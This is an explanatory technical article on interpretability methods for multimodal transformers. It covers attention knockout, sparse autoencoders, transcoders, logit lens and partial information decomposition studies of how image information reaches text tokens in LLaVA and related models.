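# Interpretability Methods for Cross-Modal Information Flow in Multimodal Transformers

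## How images and text share one residual stream

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes more than one kind of data, usually images and text. Such models can caption photographs and answer questions about them. Research on cross-modal information flow examines where in the network information from an image reaches the text representations, what form it takes there, and which components then use it. The interest is partly practical, because vision-language models sometimes describe things that are not in the image. Tracing the path from image to answer would help distinguish answers based on the image from guesses.

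Most of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, and researchers developed most of them on text-only models. They carry over fairly directly because vision-language models are usually built around an ordinary language model.

### From a picture to a row of tokens

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan et al., 2024) describes the usual design as three parts. A vision encoder, often the image half of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), divides the picture into equal patches and computes a vector for each. An adapter, which can be as small as one linear layer, converts these vectors into a form the language model can accept. The language model is a decoder, which reads a sequence of vectors and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

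The model looks up each text token's vector in a table of word embeddings. An image token has no entry in that table, so the model uses the vector produced by the adapter. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the input as a single list of image vectors followed by text vectors. The number of image tokens is a design decision. One captioning model that Parekh and colleagues study compresses each picture into ten tokens, while other models keep one per patch.

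Developers may train only the adapter for the combined task. Parekh and colleagues note that training a few million parameters in the adapter can be enough, with the encoder and the language model both frozen. The language model then processes image vectors with weights trained only on text, and nobody has fully explained why this works.

### The update equation

Inside the decoder each position holds a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream, and their description of it underlies nearly all later work: every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. A layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle). At any one position its effect is

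h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the state after layer l, a(l) is the vector that attention adds and f(l) is the vector that the MLP adds. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each component reads it, as most work of this kind does.

Which component can carry information from image to text depends on which positions it reads. For a single attention head, with i as the receiving position, the update is

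aᵢ(l) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W hⱼ(l−1)

The attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i draws from position j, and the weights over all j sum to 1. The matrix W sets which part of the source vector the head copies and in which direction the copy lands. A layer runs several heads side by side and adds up their outputs. The MLP computes

fᵢ(l) = MLP(hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l))

and here the index j is gone. At a text position the MLP reads the vector at that position, with attention's contribution already in it, and nothing else. Attention is therefore the only route between positions. If the text positions gave zero weight to the image positions in every layer, the model would return the same answer for every picture.

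Elhage and colleagues observe that where a head attends (the weights A) is separable from what it copies from there (the matrix W). A plot of attention weights therefore shows only where the head attends.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that in transformers generally, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform features and retrieve stored facts. An MLP therefore cannot retrieve information from the image itself, but it can transform image information that attention has already brought over into something new, such as a signal that makes a particular answer more likely.

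The attention mask limits which way information can flow between image and text. Zhang and colleagues study decoders with a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier ones. When the image tokens come first, text tokens can attend to them but not the reverse, so the computation at the image positions is the same whatever the question is. Other models relax the mask and let image tokens attend to one another in both directions. Some keep separate image and text streams that interact only through attention.

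When the update equation is applied at every layer, the state after layer l is the sum of the input vector and every a and f up to that point. Elhage and colleagues stress that a contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream also gets crowded. By their count, the MLPs in the first half of a 50-layer model have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A researcher who inspects the state at that depth sees only the sum of all these contributions.

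### Four objects of analysis

A method can examine attention edges, the links from one position to another, by reading their weights or cutting them. It can also examine the state h(l), or a single update, a(l) or f(l), before it is added to the residual stream. Or it can examine the function that turns a component's input into its update, which applies to all inputs, whereas states and updates are vectors from a particular run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, another survey, likewise list attention matrices, residual states, head outputs and MLP outputs as separate objects of study.

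Parekh and colleagues study the state because it holds what the model has computed over all previous layers, whereas a and f each belong to one layer. For the same reason, the state is poorly suited to identifying what each layer contributed.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates. The first measures "a dog is in the picture", the second measures "the question asks for an animal", and the third makes the model more likely to answer "dog". An image position holds (2,0,0) and a text position holds (0,1,0). A filler token has a value (the vector an attention head would copy from it) of zero.

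At the text position, one attention head gives weight 0.5 to the image and 0.5 to the filler, and copies values unchanged. It adds 0.5 × (2,0,0) = (1,0,0) to the text position, which becomes (1,1,0). The MLP has one unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The unit outputs 1 and adds (0,0,1), so the final state is (1,1,1).

Blocking the edge from image to text sends all the attention to the filler, so the head writes nothing and the unit computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The text position stays at (0,1,0).

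| Condition | Attention update | MLP update | Final text state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | (1,0,0) | (0,0,1) | (1,1,1) |
| Image edge blocked | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,1,0) |
| Filler edge blocked | (2,0,0) | (0,0,2) | (2,1,2) |

Attention weights alone do not distinguish the image from the filler, since both have a weight of 0.5. Blocking the attention edge to the image shows that the answer depends on it. However, a changed output does not prove that the blocked token supplied information. In the bottom row, blocking the filler also changes the result, even though the filler carries no information, because its attention weight moves to the image and doubles what the head copies.

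The state (1,1,1) shows that the text position now holds the dog and answer signals, but not how they got there. A text token that had contained the word "dog" from the start could look the same.

The updates show that attention supplied the first coordinate and the MLP the third, but not under what condition the MLP wrote. A unit that ignored the question and computed only ReLU(x₁) would also have written (0,0,1), and blocking the image would also have reduced its output to zero. Only a run with a different question would distinguish the two units.

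The function's formula shows that when the dog signal is 1, the unit activates only if the question signal is also present. Finding where the dog signal came from requires going back to the attention edge. The same MLP runs at every position, and at the image position (2,0,0), if attention adds nothing there, the unit computes ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1. A strong enough dog signal therefore activates the unit without a question signal, so interpreting the unit as "dog and question" is correct for only part of its input range.

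### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The individual axes of a real model's residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for features instead, which are learned directions in the space of activations. Each feature has a strength on every input and ideally stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues define features more strictly, requiring a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it.

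Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Three dimensions have room for only three perpendicular directions, so a fourth feature would have to overlap with the others. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced that pattern in small artificial networks, though it treats the geometry found there as a much less certain guide to real models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons with mixed responses can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

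A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It expands an activation into a much larger set of candidate features, allows only a few of them to be active, and rebuilds the original activation from those few. A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target, as Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, set out in a common notation:

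features = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), prediction = W₂ · features + b₂

Training minimises the squared distance between the prediction and a target y, plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. For an SAE, y is the input x, while for a transcoder, x is the MLP's input and y is its output.

Damianos and colleagues call the SAE a state-based decomposition and the transcoder a functional one, and they argue that standard SAEs are fundamentally unable to isolate the updates behind cross-modal interaction. Stated that broadly, the claim conflates the choice between an SAE and a transcoder with the choice of which vector to decompose. An SAE can take any vector as input, including an update, and the SAEs in their own comparison work on MLP outputs. However, an SAE applied to an update still doesn't show which input pattern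 caused the MLP to produce it.

If every question in the toy model's training data asks for an animal, the text position ends up at either (1,1,1) or (0,1,0). The sparsest description of the difference is a single feature along (1,0,1), so an SAE trained on the states would combine what attention copied with what the MLP computed. An SAE trained on the MLP's update would find (0,0,1) on its own. A transcoder would also find it, together with an input pattern that triggers it. But like any functional decomposition, the transcoder is limited by the range of inputs it is trained on. Because the second coordinate is always 1, it cannot distinguish ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from ReLU(x₁) and may learn the wrong rule.

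Some direct evidence suggests that the transcoder's target helps. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Exactly eight units fire in each of its MLPs at each position, so the correct decomposition of every MLP output is known. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 features, the true number of units. For each vector that a real unit writes, they found the closest learned vector and measured the cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The ranking was the same at other sparsity levels and for other variants of the two methods.

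The test favours the transcoder because this model's MLP is itself a sparse layer of almost exactly the transcoder's form. A transcoder could in principle copy it outright, which would not be possible with an ordinary MLP. The model is also tiny and has never processed an image.

The update equation implies a more basic limit on transcoders. A transcoder imitates an MLP, and an MLP cannot move information from image to text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a transcoder in place of each MLP, and paths from image to text in such a model must still run through attention. Barez and colleagues note that circuits found with cross-layer transcoders, a closely related method, take the attention patterns as given and do not explain them.

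### Correlation and intervention

Much of the evidence about features is correlational. A researcher finds that a direction is active whenever the picture contains a dog, or trains a probe, a simple classifier, to read "dog" off the state at a text position. Both findings show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the example, the final state (1,1,1) still contains the dog signal in its first coordinate, and a probe would find it. If later layers read only the third coordinate, setting the first to zero at that point would change nothing, whereas zeroing the third would remove the push towards "dog".

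That kind of test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and testing whether it is sufficient. A component is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from a different, corrupted input. Sets of components are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and according to their survey a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

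Redundancy, like the filler token, can make an intervention misleading. If a second head had copied the same dog signal to the text position, blocking the first would still have left (1,1,0) there before the MLP, and the unit would have fired anyway. Models have many heads in many layers, so if blocking a single edge makes no difference, that is only weak evidence that no information was passing through it.

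## Blocking attention between image and question tokens in LLaVA

Image information can reach a text position only through attention, so a direct way to trace its path is to block attention between selected positions and see how the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues did this for questions about photographs in a study posted in November 2024 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They used four open models from the LLaVA series, all with the usual three-part design. Several later studies copy their procedure, and at least one disputes their interpretation of the results.

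### Cutting an edge

An attention head first computes a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant position j is to position i. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Mᵢₖ)

In the attention mask M, an entry Mᵢⱼ of 0 leaves the attention score unchanged, while an entry of minus infinity makes the exponential zero, so position i gives no weight to position j. A causal decoder already uses minus infinity to block attention from earlier positions to later ones. Attention knockout, which researchers first used in 2023 to study how text-only models recall facts, blocks additional pairs of positions in the same way. To block attention from the question to the image, Zhang and colleagues set Mᵢⱼ to minus infinity wherever i is a question position and j is an image position, in every head of the chosen layers, and leave all other entries unchanged.

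They block nine adjacent layers at a time, a central layer and the four on either side, and then move the centre through the network. For each centre they compute

(p₂ − p₁) / p₁

where p₁ is the probability that the intact model gives its answer and p₂ the probability of the same answer after the block. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as −60%.

The questions come from GQA, a dataset of real photographs with boxes marking the objects. Zhang and colleagues chose six question types, with about 920 image-question pairs each. Some offer a choice ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"). Others ask what two objects have in common, whether something is present, or where an object is in the picture. The selection favours questions the models handle well, because average accuracy on each type exceeds 80% and the analysis of each model covers only the questions it answered correctly.

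### Two drops in the answer's probability

The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. Blocking attention from question tokens to image tokens had the largest effect when the window was centred on layers 0 to 4, reducing the answer's probability by about 60% on average across the six question types. A smaller drop near layer 10 averaged about 21% on four of the types and was weaker for comparisons and yes/no questions.

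Zhang and colleagues then divided the image patches into those that overlap an object named in the question and those that don't. Blocking the patches outside the object accounted for most of the early drop, while blocking the object's patches accounted for most of the drop near layer 10. They conclude that the model first adds general information about the whole image to the question tokens, then adds the details relevant to the question.

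The model produces its answer at the last position of the input. Blocking attention from that position to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight one on questions about an object's location. Blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers cut the answer's probability by up to about 30%. Information from the image therefore seems to reach the last position through the question. When the researchers gave the underlying language model detailed written captions instead of a picture, the last position took information directly from the captions in the lower layers, so the indirect route is not simply how that language model handles any long context.

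The image tokens contribute little in the upper layers. Removing all of them from the last 20 layers of a related model, LLaVA-v1.6-13B, left accuracy intact and cut running time by about 40%.

### When the answer appears

To see when the answer forms, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens. A language model ends by multiplying the state at the last position by an unembedding matrix E, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state after an earlier layer l:

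P(l) = softmax(E h(l))

In LLaVA-1.5-13b, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rises sharply around the middle layers, from near zero to between 20% and 70% depending on the question type. By then the image information has already reached the question tokens, and the last position is still receiving information from them. The probability of the lower-case answer then falls, and the capitalised form replaces it after layer 20. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model determines the content of its answer before the form. The LLaVA model built on Llama 3 skips the lower-case stage, perhaps because it produces a line break before the answer.

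The order of events fits the knockout results, but the lens, like a probe, is only correlational. It also treats an intermediate state as though the remaining layers did nothing, so a probability near zero at layer 10 can mean either that the answer is absent or that it lies in a direction E does not decode.

The lens's output can also be hard to interpret. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the lens to argue that early layers recognise what kind of task a question sets. For "What kind of apple is this?", they point to "typen" among the top words at layers 7 to 9. But the other words in those lists are mostly unrelated fragments such as "sterd" and "publique", and with up to ten words per layer, a reader who expects a relevant word may find one by chance.

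### Does the early drop show a transfer of image content?

A knockout removes the blocked positions' contribution, but it also shifts their weight onto the remaining positions, as happened with the filler token in the three-dimensional example. If the blocked positions held a total weight m, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m). With m = 0.8, the head copies five times as much from each remaining position.

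In real models, many tokens behave like that filler. Researchers call them attention sinks because they absorb a lot of attention weight but contribute little. If image tokens serve as sinks in the first layers, blocking attention to them would damage the computation even if no image content were moving to the question tokens.

Fan and colleagues tested this directly by moving all attention from the text to the image onto one image token, rather than cutting it. The text positions then give the image as much weight as before but can attend to only one of the 576 patches. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, with layers counted from 1.

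| Layers changed | Intact | Image attention blocked | Image attention moved to one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 61.95 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 9–15 | 61.95 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

When attention is blocked in the first two layers, one token is enough to restore all the lost accuracy. The choice of token hardly matters, since accuracy stayed between 61.55 and 61.98 across four different choices. The same fix does not work in layers 9 to 15, so the loss in those layers does come from missing image content.

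In further tests, the early damage came from the first layer. Blocking the image there lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two LLaVA models from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking it in layers 2 to 7, where the system prompt (the fixed text that opens the input) could serve as the sink instead, lowered the average only to 72.1.

Zhang and colleagues found the 60% drop with nine-layer windows centred on layers 0 to 4. These are exactly the windows that include the first layer, so blocking attention in that layer alone could have caused the whole drop.

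The sink explanation has gaps too. After the image encoder has processed a single patch, its vector may hold information about the whole scene, so routing the attention to a patch from an unrelated photograph would be a stricter test. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the difference between object patches and the rest. Fan and colleagues found that hiding either half of the image tokens in the shallow layers barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the remaining tokens can absorb the attention. Yet in the earlier experiment, blocking attention to the other patches sharply lowered the probability even though the object's patches remained available.

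Two differences between the studies may explain this. First, accuracy is a less sensitive measure than probability, because an answer can lose much of its probability and still be the model's first choice. Second, Fan and colleagues ran much of their analysis on the 7-billion-parameter model, where Zhang and colleagues also saw a much smaller early drop.

Zhang and colleagues ran one check related to sinks. They set aside patches with unusually large vectors, about 3 in 576, which earlier research had linked to global image information, and the pattern did not change. That rules out these few patches as the cause, but blocking the rest still redistributes the attention they would have received.

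Most of the early drop looks like damage to the computation, so it is weak evidence that the model transfers a general impression of the picture. The drop near layer 10 is stronger evidence of transfer because it depends on the patches the question is about, and the loss in the middle layers remains when total attention to the image is kept constant.

### Windows, detours and easy questions

Window width affects the result. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one question type with windows of 1 to 15 layers. They found two drops at every width, but the drops deepened and gradually merged as the window widened. A curve drawn with nine-layer windows therefore locates a transfer only to within several layers. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), a later knockout study, uses three-layer windows and reports that its findings hold for other widths.

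A narrow window has the opposite problem. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) found in *Map the Flow* that information gets around a block that is too narrow, because what the text positions picked up in other layers remains in the residual stream. Later layers can also read from the image what an earlier one missed. In Fan and colleagues' results, skipping image processing at layer 20 alone lowered GQA accuracy from 61.95 to 61.66, while discarding the image tokens from layer 20 onwards lowered it to 59.13. Testing only layer 20 would have suggested that the model had little further use for the image by then.

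Restricting the analysis to correct answers is practical because a wrong answer offers no successful use of the image to trace. But it leaves out the cases that matter most for explaining why models describe things that are not there. Kim and colleagues examined some of these cases by tracing the wrong answers in failed examples from one video task. These answers took a route through the question to the last position that resembled the route of correct answers, so a normal-looking route does not indicate that an answer is right. The errors seemed to begin earlier, while the model was still combining video frames.

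The restriction also doesn't remove lucky guesses. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a benchmark with four options per question, on which the paper's main model scores about 42%. If that model picked an option at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 45% of its correct answers would be guesses.

### Newer models and video

The LLaVA models in the original study are old by the field's standards, and even their results differed in some places. The model built on Llama 3 showed one drop where the others showed two, although analyzing the object's patches separately from the rest still suggested two overlapping stages.

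Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, again with nine-layer windows, on a LLaVA-NeXT model that they had trained further on video. Video information reached the question tokens in the early-to-middle layers and moved from there to the last position in the middle-to-late layers. They then kept only the pathways they had identified and closed all others, which left 42% of the attention edges. Accuracy on the video benchmark TVBench went from 51.5 to 51.2. Closing the same number of edges at random lowered it to 40.1.

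That result is also relevant to the early drop. In Kim and colleagues' example ranges, question tokens could attend to video tokens only in layers 6 to 20. If those ranges apply to this model, it performed almost as well as before even with the early transfer completely blocked. However, random blocking is a fairly weak control because it also cuts edges inside the chosen pathways.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues extended the method to sound with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video and audio together, using a window of seven layers. Information from both inputs reached the question tokens in the middle layers, then moved to the last position in the late layers. Questions about what someone said drew on both video and audio, while questions about what someone did drew mainly on the video. When the input mixed separate images and sound clips with text, information took several parallel routes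 instead of one.

Their study also shows that attention weights can mislead. At layer 31, the last position suddenly gives much more attention to the video, mostly to a few sink tokens. Yet blocking all text tokens from attending to the video and audio from that layer onward barely changed accuracy, which went from 42.24% to 42.52%. *FlowMM* (2025) infers from attention scores in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that shallow layers work within one modality and deeper layers combine modalities, so its conclusion calls for caution.

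Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 billion parameters, on choosing between two nearly identical Italian descriptions of a video. They blocked attention in every layer at once, which prevents information from bypassing the block through other layers but cannot show which layers transfer it. They found that visual information enters mainly at the two candidate descriptions and much less at the instruction before them. The instruction was the same for every video, so it did not specify which visual details were relevant. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) also blocks attention in every layer at once, in LLaVA-1.6-7B, to test an information-theoretic account of the transfer.

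Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar. In their attribute and category questions, the later transfer went largely to the correct option rather than the wrong one. In questions about spatial relations, where the options come in the middle of the sentence, more of it went to the rest of the question. The positions that receive image information therefore depend on the prompt's wording as well as the model.

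Across these studies, image information reaches the answer through intermediate text, mostly in the early-to-middle or middle layers. The large drop from blocking attention at the very start of the network is much less consistent. All these models are small and open, since a knockout requires access to the attention mask, which nobody outside the companies has for the leading commercial systems.

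### Models that send the image through one token

All the models so far attach an image encoder to an existing language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares four models of this general kind with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both. In all six, a special end-of-image token separates the image from the text. The researchers stopped the text from attending either to this token or to all the image tokens before it. The table gives some of the scores on question answering (VQAv2), captioning (MS-COCO) and naming an animal (ImageNet), each of which has its own scale.

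| Model | Blocked for the text | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
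| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, the end-of-image token collects information from the image, and the text tokens get that information from it. Serra and colleagues call this a narrow gate. In LLaVA-OneVision and the other three models with a pretrained language model, the text tokens get the information from many image tokens. Emu3 falls in between, because blocking the image tokens lowered its VQAv2 performance more than blocking the gate did.

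In the ImageNet column, blocking only Chameleon's image tokens caused no loss because the picture's content had moved to a position just outside the blocked set. Any knockout study risks missing such a position, and someone who ran only this test might have wrongly concluded that the text did not use the picture.

LLaVA-OneVision's score of 0.00 on VQAv2 is suspect for a different reason. A model that receives no visual information can still answer "yes" to a yes/no question and will sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that the block disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. The early drop in LLaVA-1.5 is ambiguous in the same way.

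Serra and colleagues avoided that ambiguity with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. They took the end-of-image token's activation from a run on a picture of one animal and inserted it into a run on a picture of another. This blocked no attention edges, so no attention weight had to be redistributed. The patch made the first animal more probable than the second in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. For Chameleon and Emu3, this is stronger evidence than the knockout because it shows that the activation at this token carries the animal's identity and that this information affects the model's text output.

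Models learn to use the gate during training, and further training can change this. Ordinary fine-tuning left the gate in place. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, it learned to pass the information through other tokens, and blocking the gate afterwards did much less harm.

The cause of the gate is less clear. Serra and colleagues suggest a combination of training from scratch, generating images as well as text, and using an image encoder that captures local detail rather than meaning. Generating images cannot be enough on its own, since two models without a gate, Janus and VILA-U, also do it. Chameleon and Emu3 share all three properties, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from scratch from that of the encoder.

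## Splitting predictive information into visual, linguistic and joint parts

Knockouts show which positions an answer depends on, but not whether the model got the answer from the picture alone, from the wording of the question, or only by combining the two. *How Vision Becomes Language*, a preprint from February 2026, tries to measure these contributions separately at every layer of two LLaVA models. It concludes that the models translate visual evidence into language and do little fusing of the two.

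### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The measurement uses partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced. PID builds on mutual information, I(X;Y), the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth 1 bit. If V stands for the image's representation, L for the text's and Y for the answer, PID divides what V and L together reveal about Y into four parts:

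I(V,L;Y) = R + Uᵥ + Uₗ + S

The redundant part R is available from either source. Uᵥ is available only from the image (vision-unique) and Uₗ only from the text (language-unique). The synergy S is available only from both together. Two more equations cover what each source reveals by itself:

I(V;Y) = R + Uᵥ

I(L;Y) = R + Uₗ

Suppose V and L are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ. Knowing either bit alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(V;Y) and I(L;Y) are both zero. Since no part can be negative, R, Uᵥ and Uₗ must also be zero. V and L together determine Y, so the full one bit of information they provide about Y is synergy.

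If V and L are both copies of Y, each provides 1 bit about Y alone, and together they still provide 1 bit. Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives R − S = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the whole bit is redundant.

In these two cases the equations have only one non-negative solution. Usually they have many, because there are three equations for four unknowns (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025, *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*). PID users must therefore add a definition of redundancy, and different definitions can give very different results.

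### From activations to four numbers

*How Vision Becomes Language* covers LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, which both have 32 layers. The questions come from GQA and fall into six types, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. At every layer, V is the average of the states at the image positions, and L is the average at the question positions.

Each average has 4,096 dimensions, far too many for estimating a probability distribution from 900 examples. The paper's estimator, PID Flow, works in three steps:

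1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the averages vary most and keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the variance.
2. A normalizing flow, a neural network whose every operation is reversible, reshapes the data until they are roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped). A reversible change to one variable loses no information about another, so the mutual information should stay the same.
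3. For Gaussian variables, mutual information has a closed form, I(A;B) = −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.87 gives 1 bit. PID Flow then sets R to the smaller of I(V;Y) and I(L;Y), and the three equations give the other parts.

### Language-unique information dominates the last layer

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vision-unique information peaks at layer 0 or 1 and then declines. Language-unique information rises slightly, dips around layer 13 and climbs steeply from about layer 19. Redundancy typically grows between layers 10 and 20. The table gives the last layer's values in bits and synergy's share, calculated from those values.

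| Question type | R | Uᵥ | Uₗ | S | Uₗ share | S share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 1.13 | 2.01 | 14.18 | 1.71 | 74.5% | 9.0% |
| Choose a category | 7.74 | 5.31 | 15.40 | 3.54 | 48.1% | 11.1% |
| Choose a spatial relation | 0.13 | 0.50 | 18.83 | 0.65 | 93.6% | 3.2% |
| Compare attributes | 0.22 | 0.01 | 24.54 | 0.83 | 95.9% | 3.2% |
| Logical selection | 0.07 | 0.58 | 12.62 | 0.35 | 92.7% | 2.6% |
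| Locate an object | 0.03 | 0.00 | 22.70 | 0.59 | 97.3% | 2.5% |

The abstract summarises this as about 82% language-unique information and below 2% synergy, and the introduction adds about 6% vision-unique information. The language and vision figures match the table, but the synergy figure does not. No question type has synergy below 2%, and average synergy is 5.7% of the average total, which is still a small share.

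The results for LLaVA-1.6-7B were nearly the same, with a language-unique share of 80.7% and layer-by-layer curves that had an average correlation of 0.96 with the older model's. The result is therefore repeatable, but the two models have the same image encoder, number of layers and language model family, so an artefact of the estimator would probably appear in both.

### Copying alone turns synergy into "language"

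The paper's interpretation depends on what counts as language. L is all the information in the question positions at a given layer, and in the knockout studies, image information had already reached those positions by the middle layers.

In the XOR example, an image position holds one bit, a question position holds the other, and the answer is their XOR. At the input, all the information about the answer is synergy (S = 1). Then one attention head copies the image bit to the question position, which now determines the answer by itself, while the image position alone still gives no information about the answer. The decomposition has changed to Uₗ = 1, although the model has not translated anything or computed the XOR.

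If an MLP at the question position then computes the XOR, the model has fused the two sources in any ordinary sense, but the decomposition still gives Uₗ = 1 and S = 0. Translation and fusion would both produce a large language-unique share in late layers, so that share cannot distinguish between them. The paper's closing description, "language-space decision making under visually conditioned representations", is closer to what the measurements could support than its claim that the models don't fuse.

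The timing also fits the translation account poorly. In the attention-sink tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy depended on image content reaching the text in layers 9 to 15, where language-unique information is near its lowest. The growth in redundancy fits copying better, since content that attention copies from the image to the text is then available in both. The steep rise after layer 19 comes after most of the transfer, so it probably reflects something else.

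### What the knockout changed

To test the account causally, the researchers blocked attention from question tokens to image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B and repeated the decomposition. They predicted that, in the last layer, vision-unique information would rise because it would stay at the image positions, synergy would rise because the model would have to rely on joint processing, and the total would rise because this would be less efficient.

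All three held for spatial relations and logical selection. For spatial relations, vision-unique information rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, synergy from 0.85 to 1.07 and the total from 23.20 to 25.20. For questions about an object's location, synergy and the total also rose, but vision-unique information stayed at zero. The total fell slightly for the other three question types. The researchers attribute the weak effects on attribute and category choices to redundancy, which would give the model other ways to reach the answer.

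The translation account also implies that language-unique information should fall sharply, because the block leaves the question positions with almost no access to the image. But it changed by between −3% and +10%, and it rose on both types where the three predictions held. The researchers attribute the rises to compensation. A simpler explanation is that most of what the estimator labels language-unique never came from the image.

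The rise in "trapped" information is also hard to interpret because the paper defines Y as a discrete task label in the main text and as the model's score for the correct answer in the appendix. Image positions in LLaVA cannot attend to the question, so the block leaves their states unchanged. If Y is the task label, I(V;Y) cannot change either, but R + Uᵥ, which equals I(V;Y), rose from 0.87 to 1.00 bits for spatial relations. If Y is the model's score, I(V;Y) can change because the block alters that score, but then the rise would not show that visual evidence was trapped.

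Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. The paper lists the unblocked model's synergy on category questions as 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 in another. This 0.20-bit gap is larger than the knockout's effect on synergy in four of the six question types.

### Can the estimates be right?

The totals in LLaVA-1.5-7B run from 13.6 to 32 bits, which is too much for a discrete answer. Even if a thousand questions all had different answers, the answer would carry only about 10 bits. If Y is a continuous score, there is no such limit, but 20 bits would require the averaged states to leave only about a trillionth of the score's variance unexplained. The paper calls its terms "operational proxies" and warns against taking their absolute values literally, but the 82% is a ratio of those values.

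The flow step may be one source of error. Reversible transformations preserve mutual information when they apply to each variable separately. PID Flow draws on a method by Zhao and colleagues, who train separate flows for the two sources and the target. The appendix of *How Vision Becomes Language* instead describes flows that take a source and the target together, which can destroy the mutual information between them. For example, if y is x plus independent noise, the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x) is reversible, but its second output is only the noise, which contains no information about x.

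The redundancy rule doesn't match the results either. If R is the smaller of I(V;Y) and I(L;Y), subtracting it from both makes one unique part zero. For category questions, the table lists unique parts of 5.31 and 15.40 bits, which no single application of the formula can produce.

The paper calls its rule I_min, the name of Williams and Beer's original measure, but the two can give different results. The paper's rule takes the minimum of the two averages, while the original measure takes the smaller value for each possible outcome and then averages. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, with three equally likely outcomes, the original measure gives each source a third of a bit of unique information, while the paper's rule gives neither source any.

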